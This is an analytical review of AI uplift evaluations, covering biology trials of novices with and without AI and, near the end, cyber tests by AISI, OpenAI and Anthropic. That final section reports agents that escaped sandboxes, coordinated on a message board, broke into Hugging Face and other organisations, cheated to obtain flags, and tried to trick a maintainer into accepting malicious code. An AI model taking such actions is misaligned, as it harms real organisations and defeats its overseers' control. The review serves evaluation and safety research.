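Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which is different from a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053, or 1 to 19.

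Statisticians usually estimate an odds ratio with a logistic model, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{question}} + \beta T$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, and $T$ is 1 for a person with AI and 0 for a person without it. The first two terms account for differences in people's ability and in question difficulty, and $e^{\beta}$ is the odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe models of this type in their analysis of participants' notes, and the headline figure probably came from a similar model.

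The adjusted accuracies, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, fit this reading. An accuracy of 5% is equivalent to odds of 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The ratio of 17% to 5% is only 3.4. If the baseline is exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies with AI of about 12% to 27%. "About 12 more correct answers per hundred" would have been a clearer headline. Ten people supplied the answers to six of the eight task sets, so the result is also less certain for novices in general than one would expect from the number of questions.

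Absolute accuracy remained low, at 17%, and *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, argues that this makes the multiplier less impressive. The score is better than it looks, because several of the tests use all-or-nothing marking and experts scored only 22.2% on VCT. Novices without AI did little better on VCT than someone guessing.

The objection is stronger if the question is whether a novice with AI could complete a dangerous project. Suppose a project requires solving three unrelated problems, each as hard as a VCT question. At the scores in the trial, a novice with AI would solve all three about 1 time in 47, and a novice without AI about 1 time in 7,500. AI makes success 160 times as likely, but the novice would still very probably fail. People can try again after failing, so the true chances could be higher in both cases.

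*Novice Uplift?* also claims that the generous time limits explain more of the gap between this trial and earlier ones than better models do. That is doubtful for the GPT-4 trial, since only 2 of its 100 participants failed to finish in time.

The post also questions the finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, arguing that only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger refusals. That claim goes too far, because Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when SecureBio tested the model on its own. Participants who met a refusal could try another model.

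The figure comes from an automated reading of participants' notes, in which anyone who did not mention a difficulty counts as having had none. The percentages for the AI condition match counts out of 77, although the trial had only 57 participants, so some people were apparently counted more than once.

### Scoring people and models together

On most of the task sets with available data, the best model working alone outscored novices who were using models. A trial that compares only people with and without AI would miss this. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and propose a synergy ratio in addition to the uplift ratio:

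$$S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

A value above 1 means people and AI together do better than either does alone. The table shows the formula applied to scores from Zhang and colleagues.

| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
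| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) | at most about 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (broad expert knowledge) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | at most about 1.3 |

Zhang and colleagues take the result on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks. But some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which may be a simpler explanation. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because of this.

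Novices may do worse than the models partly because they don't know when to trust them. About half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Even when participants with AI said they were 100% confident, their answers earned an average score of only about 45%.

For text-only tasks, the model's score when working alone matters for judging risk, because an attacker can paste in the question and copy out the answer. A novice could also improve by learning to rely on the model more, even if the model stayed the same. Uplift measured among inexperienced users may therefore understate how much the same model would help experienced ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying users' familiarity with the model, the tools around it and the computing power available to it, to see which conditions increase uplift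 most.

To predict which new models need a human trial, they suggest a regression that relates uplift in existing trials to benchmark scores. The idea is sensible, but there is still little data. Their review lists nine public evaluations, several of them Anthropic's, and gives ratios for only five. Those five used different tasks and scoring scales, so a regression fitted to them would have little predictive value.

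### Another model as the baseline

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a different kind of baseline. Beam is the AI company's first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download, so the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and had no group without AI.

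Twenty people with at most an undergraduate education and no scientific or technical background had five hours to write a plan for producing a known pathogen in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had and without any other source of help. An expert marked each plan against 14 indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed successfully through the required stages.

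The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1. Only three people in the trial scored above zero, one with Beam and two with Kimi K3, which is the most even split possible.

Reflection concluded that, given the small sample and the outlier, it could say only that neither model offers novices material uplift. That is a strong conclusion, and a small sample is a reason to draw a weaker one. One success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45% for the true chance that a novice using Kimi K3 reaches a score like the outlier's.

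Reflection could reply that Beam cannot have added more points than its users scored, which was almost none. This argument would be stronger if the participants had also been allowed to use the internet, as a real attacker would be. Some might have done better with both than with either alone. The many zeros are also a weakness in the test, because a model that gives no help would produce the same score as one that takes novices halfway to their first indicator.

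Even a reliable difference between Beam and Kimi K3 would leave Beam's uplift over the internet unknown. If $B$, $K$ and $I$ are the average scores with Beam, with Kimi K3 and with the internet alone, then

$$B - I = (B - K) + (K - I)$$

Reflection measured only $B - K$, which was −6.2 points. If Kimi K3 gave 20 points of uplift over the internet, a model 6 points worse would still give 14.

Both baselines can be reasonable. If attackers can already download Kimi K3, the danger added by releasing Beam depends mainly on whether Beam is more useful to them than Kimi K3. The internet without AI has also become an artificial baseline. Zhang and colleagues had to steer people away from AI summaries in an ordinary search engine. But a government that wants to know how much AI has increased the risk overall still needs to compare AI users with people who have no AI.

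Using the latest available model as the baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose developers treat a gain of 5 points as a reason for concern, and each of five successive models adds 3 points to the one before. None would cause concern, although together they would add 15 points. One careless release would also make every later model of similar ability look harmless. A trial with three groups (the internet alone, the internet with the best available model, and the internet with the new model) would avoid this problem, but it would need more participants and produce more plans.

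The comparison also assumes that the two models will remain as they were in the trial. Beam and Kimi K3 are almost equal on questions about working with viruses and other pathogens, with Beam scoring 52% against 50.5% on VCT's text-only questions and 61% against 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Kimi K3 is clearly stronger in broader biology, with 59.3% against 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 47.9% against 37.9% on World-Class Biology. The gap is wider on SecureBio's test of refusals, where Beam refused about 65% of high-risk requests and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. If Beam really was less helpful in the trial, its refusals and weaker general biology may partly explain why. However, users can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, so any safety advantage from refusals might not last long after release.

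### Plans as hazardous products

The data from a written-plan trial are the plans themselves, and the better a plan scores, the more useful it could be to an attacker. In Reflection's trial, the plan that scored 56 is both the most informative result and the document that most needs protection.

Marking a plan makes it more dangerous, because the marks show anyone who steals it which parts are wrong. The marking scheme is also sensitive, because a complete list of what a successful plan must contain is nearly a plan itself.

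Reflection developed the 14 indicators with Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that also took part in Amazon's trial. They left out several important indicators to reduce the information hazard. A plan could therefore satisfy all 14 and still fail because of something they do not cover, and a participant who solved one of the omitted problems would get no credit for it. The omissions affect the comparison between models less, provided that neither model is unusually helpful with the missing parts.

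OpenAI reduced the hazard by giving participants separate pieces of unrelated projects. Reflection asked for one continuous plan, which better tests whether a novice can put the pieces together, but it also made the participants' best work more sensitive.

Grading lets a developer publish a trial's results without publishing the plans. An expert reads each plan under controlled conditions and gives it a score. Readers comparing Beam with Kimi K3 need to know how each group scored, how the scale works and why they should trust the grader, but they don't need to see the plans. Reflection also published each participant's total, which revealed nothing about the contents of the plans but showed that one person accounted for most of the difference between the groups. If Reflection had published only the averages, Kimi K3 would have looked more than sixteen times as helpful as Beam.

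Readers still have to take the grading on trust. Reflection's trial had one expert apply the marking scheme, while OpenAI's also had a second expert confirm the scores. A developer could strengthen the evidence by asking a vetted outsider to grade a sample of plans without seeing the original scores, and publishing how often the two sets of scores agreed. This would show the plans to one more person without revealing any more of their contents to the public.

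Scores can also create an attention hazard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own results, because would-be attackers can learn from them that lack of expertise has become less of an obstacle. They published because hiding the finding would have made it harder for governments and developers to prepare, and they left out operational details. Their case for publication is reasonable, but they had run the trial themselves, so it was not a hazard review in the sense used here.

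### What a grader cannot see

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. They might not be able to obtain the materials, handle the equipment or work out why a procedure that looked correct had failed. The plan may not even show what its author understands. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and often seemed to contain the model's own text. A novice who copies a good plan gets the same score as one who understands it, but the novice who copied it is unlikely to know how to change it when something goes wrong.

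For these reasons, written-plan trials may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because a participant who makes a serious mistake on paper never finds out. In a laboratory, the same person would see the failure, and could describe it to the model and try again. A plan that scored zero after five hours might have improved greatly after several weeks of such attempts. Reflection has started early work on laboratory trials for more capable models. In Active Site's trial, novices did work in a laboratory, and the results differed from the large gains found in trials on a computer.

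## Trials in a working laboratory: the Active Site study

In a laboratory trial, participants have to carry out the advice they get, so evaluators can tell from the experiment's results whether they succeeded instead of judging how convincing a plan looks. The few public trials of this kind before 2026 were small or short.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless exercise that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

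If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or five successes would be statistically significant. The final totals also include one person in each group who completed the steps but whose samples showed none of the intended product in a chemical analysis. Without them, there were three confirmed successes with AI and two without.

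Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet-only group's results partly reflect expert help. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, because AI can't improve results much when most people can succeed without it.

A study of this size is better at showing how AI helps or misleads people than at measuring how much it helps. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, the instructions often mentioned a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers who used o1 said its answers were so long that they slowed the work. The researchers argue that uplift studies should look for such mechanisms and give up on statistical significance. That suits a study of ten people, but an official who wants to know how much a model raises a novice's chance of success needs a study with far more participants.

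### The design of the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial about fifteen times as large. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and recruited 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields.

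The threat model was a novice who tries to make a virus from its genetic sequence, a process called reverse genetics. Participants attempted harmless stand-ins for parts of that process. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The virus production task used adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were a warm-up in pipetting small volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to work out which supplies they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked.

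The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to detect and block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 people could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

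An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the draw. Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed those from both groups before handing them over for testing, so the assessors didn't know whose work they were judging. But participants inevitably knew whether they had AI.

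The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and the full statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. This limited their scope for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. They made one late change, after the trial but before anyone had compared the groups. They lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had been able to supply only small amounts of a key material.

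### Four successes against five

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
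| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

These figures include the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts all of them as not having completed the work. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

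The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have managed both. The results therefore depended heavily on which group a handful of unusually able or persistent people were assigned to, and random assignment could easily put one or two more of them in one group than in the other.

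### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of participants and on how many of them succeed. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

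Outside forecasters were less optimistic about novices, but they also expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

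The planners expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. They greatly overestimated success at cloning, where they expected 58.5% and got 18%, and at virus production, where they expected 42% and got 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial lost most of its statistical power.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 for the core tasks (a success rate of 12.3%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (17.4%). If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could finish the core tasks, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for the difference to be significant. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling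 from 6.6%.

The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that there was no uplift. The confidence interval includes a large drop in success, no effect, and a success rate more than two and a half times as high. It excludes a ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but it does not exclude a doubling, which might still worry a government.

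The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval is strong evidence against the 15-point gain forecasters had predicted and the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result, which seems right. But a gain of 6.9 points would still have doubled the number of novices able to finish.

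### Signs of a smaller benefit

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

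Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance in cell culture, but "probably improved" would be closer to the evidence. They tested only for a benefit, not for harm, which roughly halves the P-value when the AI group is ahead. They also did not correct for testing four tasks separately, arguing that each task involves a distinct skill. The standard correction would have lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.25%, and neither result would have met it.

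After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. In simplified form, their model adds one term to the logistic model given earlier for the trial by Zhang and colleagues:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + u_i + (\beta + b_j)T_i$$

As before, the first two terms account for the task ($j$) and the person ($i$), and $\beta$ is the average effect of AI. The added term, $b_j$, lets that effect vary by task. For tasks with few successes, the estimate also draws on data from the other tasks, so one lucky participant has less influence on it.

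The researchers used this model to predict how much AI would help with a "typical" task of the same kind. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI would help at all.

This is better evidence of a modest benefit than the main comparison, but the analysis was chosen after the main result was known, and five tasks provide little basis for generalising to others. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task, while a real project is a series of tasks. If three tasks were independent and each had a ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be about 2.9. In the trial, success at one task was correlated with success at others, so the combined gain may be smaller. The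 model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of molecular cloning. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that people with AI tended to get further. The AI group's lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, so the same people are counted repeatedly.

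The results also depend on which steps are counted. For virus production, the researchers had registered an intermediate milestone in advance, and the groups reached it about equally often (13.0% with AI and 13.2% without). The later analysis replaced that milestone with a lower threshold, which the AI group passed more often. It is still plausible that AI helped people start tasks and get part of the way, and someone who gets part of the way in eight weeks might finish with more time.

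### Wrong advice or missing hand skills

The models in the trial included o3, which had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but had only a small effect in the laboratory. How long this result will hold depends on why beginners failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, improved written advice may help them little, but if the advice was wrong, newer models could help them much more.

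Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Olvera points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Even pipetting depends on touch and judgement, and students sometimes need more than 50 tries to get it right.

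Some of the trial's evidence fits this account. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. But 78% of the internet group passed the pipetting test, and those who passed typically needed eight attempts rather than fifty. The test was probably easier than the delicate work Olvera has in mind. More than half of the group also succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, though that task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

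More than 80% of each group failed at cloning, which depends heavily on decisions that people can make before touching any equipment. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no better at requesting the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

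In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

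This makes it hard to treat the trial as proof that the need for hands-on skill will keep novices from benefiting from AI, or as proof that it won't. A wrong answer in a transcript may not have caused the failure that followed, because the participant may have ignored it or made a separate mistake. Correct advice from a newer model might also leave a novice stuck at the next manual step. SecureBio has some stake in the question because it develops tests of written knowledge, and the trial cast doubt on their practical relevance. One of the analysts, Jon Sanders, had also helped with the trial.

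Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience to stop people. Their case rests on their own laboratory experience, about 60 years in total, while Olvera's draws on what working biologists say about their craft. Both are expert opinion, the lowest tier of evidence. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on cell culture, but 71 of the 76 people without AI failed to complete three harmless tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Inexperience, whether in manual skill or judgement, was clearly a serious obstacle for most of them.

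Participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between success and the amount of use. This evidence is weak, because struggling participants may ask more questions, and the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a moderate drop in the odds of success to almost a tripling.

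METR adds that users may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that other companies may later build tools that make the same model more helpful. The trial could therefore understate what the models of 2025 will eventually enable people to do.

### Which simplifications were made for safety

For safety, the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, which is one of the trial's main departures from real misuse. Participants could not use what they made in one task to continue with the next, so nobody practised a complete process. The "core sequence" rate is the share of people who passed three separate tests. It is weak evidence of whether they could join the parts together or recover when an early mistake spoiled later work.

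The researchers also chose materials that could not cause disease. Active Site says that adeno-associated virus is safer to study than influenza and generally simpler to build. As with most stand-in tasks, success does not show that someone could make a virus that is harder to build, and AI might help either more or less with that harder work.

Other simplifications had different purposes. Participants could read online forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging, because help from other people would have blurred the comparison. For the same reason, they could not study the subject at home. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used a simplified cloning task. Hong and colleagues list these as limitations and do not present them as safety measures.

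The ready-made laboratory makes both groups look more capable than a person starting from nothing, while the ban on outside help makes them look less capable than someone who can consult an expert. Eight weeks is also short for a determined attacker. The rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are useful for comparing the groups, but not for estimating how many members of the public could make a virus.

We can infer even less from the trial about trained people. A biologist with bench experience might gain more from the same models, since they could recognise a bad answer and would have the manual skill to use a good one. METR expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

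### Who reviewed the hazards

Advarra, an American ethics board that reviews research for a fee, approved the trial's plan and every later amendment. A biosafety committee also approved it. Participants took safety training online and in person before they began, and safety officers watched them work without giving technical advice. These measures dealt with consent and laboratory accidents.

A ten-member advisory board, including specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, considered the information hazard. It advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. This was a stronger review than the written-plan trials had, since Zhang and colleagues themselves made the case for publishing their findings.

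The board was not fully independent. It had advised on the study's design before judging its release, and two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. The Forum's members include companies whose models were in the trial, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also helped design or run the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Registered analyses and blinded assessment protected against bias better than the board's make-up did.

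The researchers do not describe the standard the board applied or any changes it required, so readers cannot tell how strict the review was. This gap is tolerable because the tasks posed little hazard, but it would matter much more for a trial with dangerous materials or a more troubling result.

Because the tasks were harmless, the researchers could publish success rates for every task, the criteria for success, the statistical plan and the analysis code. The conversations are more sensitive because they record what models without safety classifiers told novices about laboratory work. SecureBio and RAND analysed them and published a general finding about the accuracy of the advice, which is the part most readers need.

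### Cost, and the models that came later

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose Luca Righetti was one of the study's two senior authors. That is about $12,400 per participant. METR puts the cost of VCT at roughly $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology questions, at $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial is not always more expensive than a question test. But question tests are much easier to reuse, because every new laboratory trial needs new participants and several more weeks of work.

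METR considers skilled staff a tighter limit than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so a second trial with the same tasks should be cheaper and quicker to prepare, and adding another model for participants to use costs little. But a trial large enough to detect a doubling would need more than four times as many people and almost five times the laboratory time.

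Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, so the result mainly reflects models from the first half of 2025. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced most of those models. Several later models score well above o3 on VCT, and the transcript analysis suggests that newer models also give better practical advice.

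METR proposes running such trials regularly, and Active Site has committed to repeating its own. A repeat could be planned using the measured success rate for novices without AI. Experts had disagreed widely about that rate, and the planners' overestimate of it greatly reduced the first trial's statistical power. A repeat could also test whether the main obstacle in 2025 was wrong advice or a lack of hands-on skill. If it was wrong advice, newer models should help most with cloning, where the errors were worst. If success at cloning stayed near 16% even though the models now recommended the right materials, that would greatly strengthen the case that hands-on skill is the main barrier.

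## Cyber tests and the incidents of 2026

In Active Site's trial, novices had to carry out the models' advice by hand. In a cyber test, the model can usually do the work itself by sending commands to a computer and reading the output. Evaluators can therefore rehearse a whole attack with little effort and repeat it hundreds of times. But the model is then acting as a real attacker, so outsiders are safe only if it cannot reach their systems.

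### From puzzles to live networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Anthropic's model solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

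Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so small failure rates compound. A model that succeeded at each of 32 independent steps 90% of the time, with one try at each, would complete the whole series only about 3% of the time. To complete it 30% of the time, the model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time.

AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test such a series. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

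AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well, because a gap of at least three successes would occur about 37% of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable.

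AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version got stuck in the office part of the network and was never properly tested on the industrial part, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

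Both networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text the model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. The results do not show how it would perform against a well-defended network.

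Live internet access makes a test even more realistic, because a human attacker can download tools and look things up. A model without it may look weaker than it is. However, every system the model can reach outside the simulated network belongs to somebody.

### A capable model is not yet a more capable person

AISI's tests measure capability rather than uplift, because they have no user and no comparison group. The 20-hour figure is an estimate of how long people would need, not of how many would succeed. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on more than a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI therefore has results for models alone and some for people alone, but none for people working with a model.

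As with text-only biology questions, the model's solo score still matters, because a novice who only has to start the model and give it a target should do roughly as well as the model alone. An expert who would have succeeded anyway may mostly save time.

The novice also needs a version of the model that will cooperate, enough computing power and a way into the network. Suppose a novice can gain initial access to 1 network in 50. If the model then completes 60% of attacks, the novice succeeds about once in 83 attempts. Access is the main bottleneck in this example, so a better model of the kind AISI tested could raise the success rate to at most 1 in 50 unless it also helped with access.

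A controlled trial could give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many complete the simulated attack and how quickly. Simulated networks suit such trials because they are easy to copy and a computer can score the attempts. If 5% of people succeeded without the model and 30% with it, a trial would need only about 35 people in each group. But each participant might need several days, and some would leave better able to attack a real network.

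### Three organisations' tests reach real systems

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's July 2026 run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that work through many steps without supervision. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

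OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt said about 1,200 agents used the message board. The investigators counted roughly 700 of them that joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

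The agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

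OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environment. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

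Anthropic had missed some transcripts, and in a later assessment it added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found while preparing material for METR (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

AISI's own tests caused the third disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

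Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. This comparison probably overstates the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online.

AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 (about 8%) and Anthropic's of 6 in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) don't show how dangerous the two sets of tests were relative to each other, because AISI had opened the internet on purpose, while Anthropic counted every run in which access might have been possible.

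Tasks that seemed impossible contributed to all three organisations' incidents. Some of AISI's instructions made solvable tasks seem impossible within the rules, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. But some of AISI's agents went beyond the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty tasks do not fully explain the incidents.

### Hazards during the test itself

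In the biological trials, most of the hazard came from what participants learned or wrote, and evaluators could reduce it by locking away dangerous plans or choosing harmless viruses. The cyber evaluators had chosen fictional targets, but the model could still do harm if it could reach real ones. Running the test was therefore hazardous in itself, as was publishing details of weaknesses before the systems' owners had repaired them.

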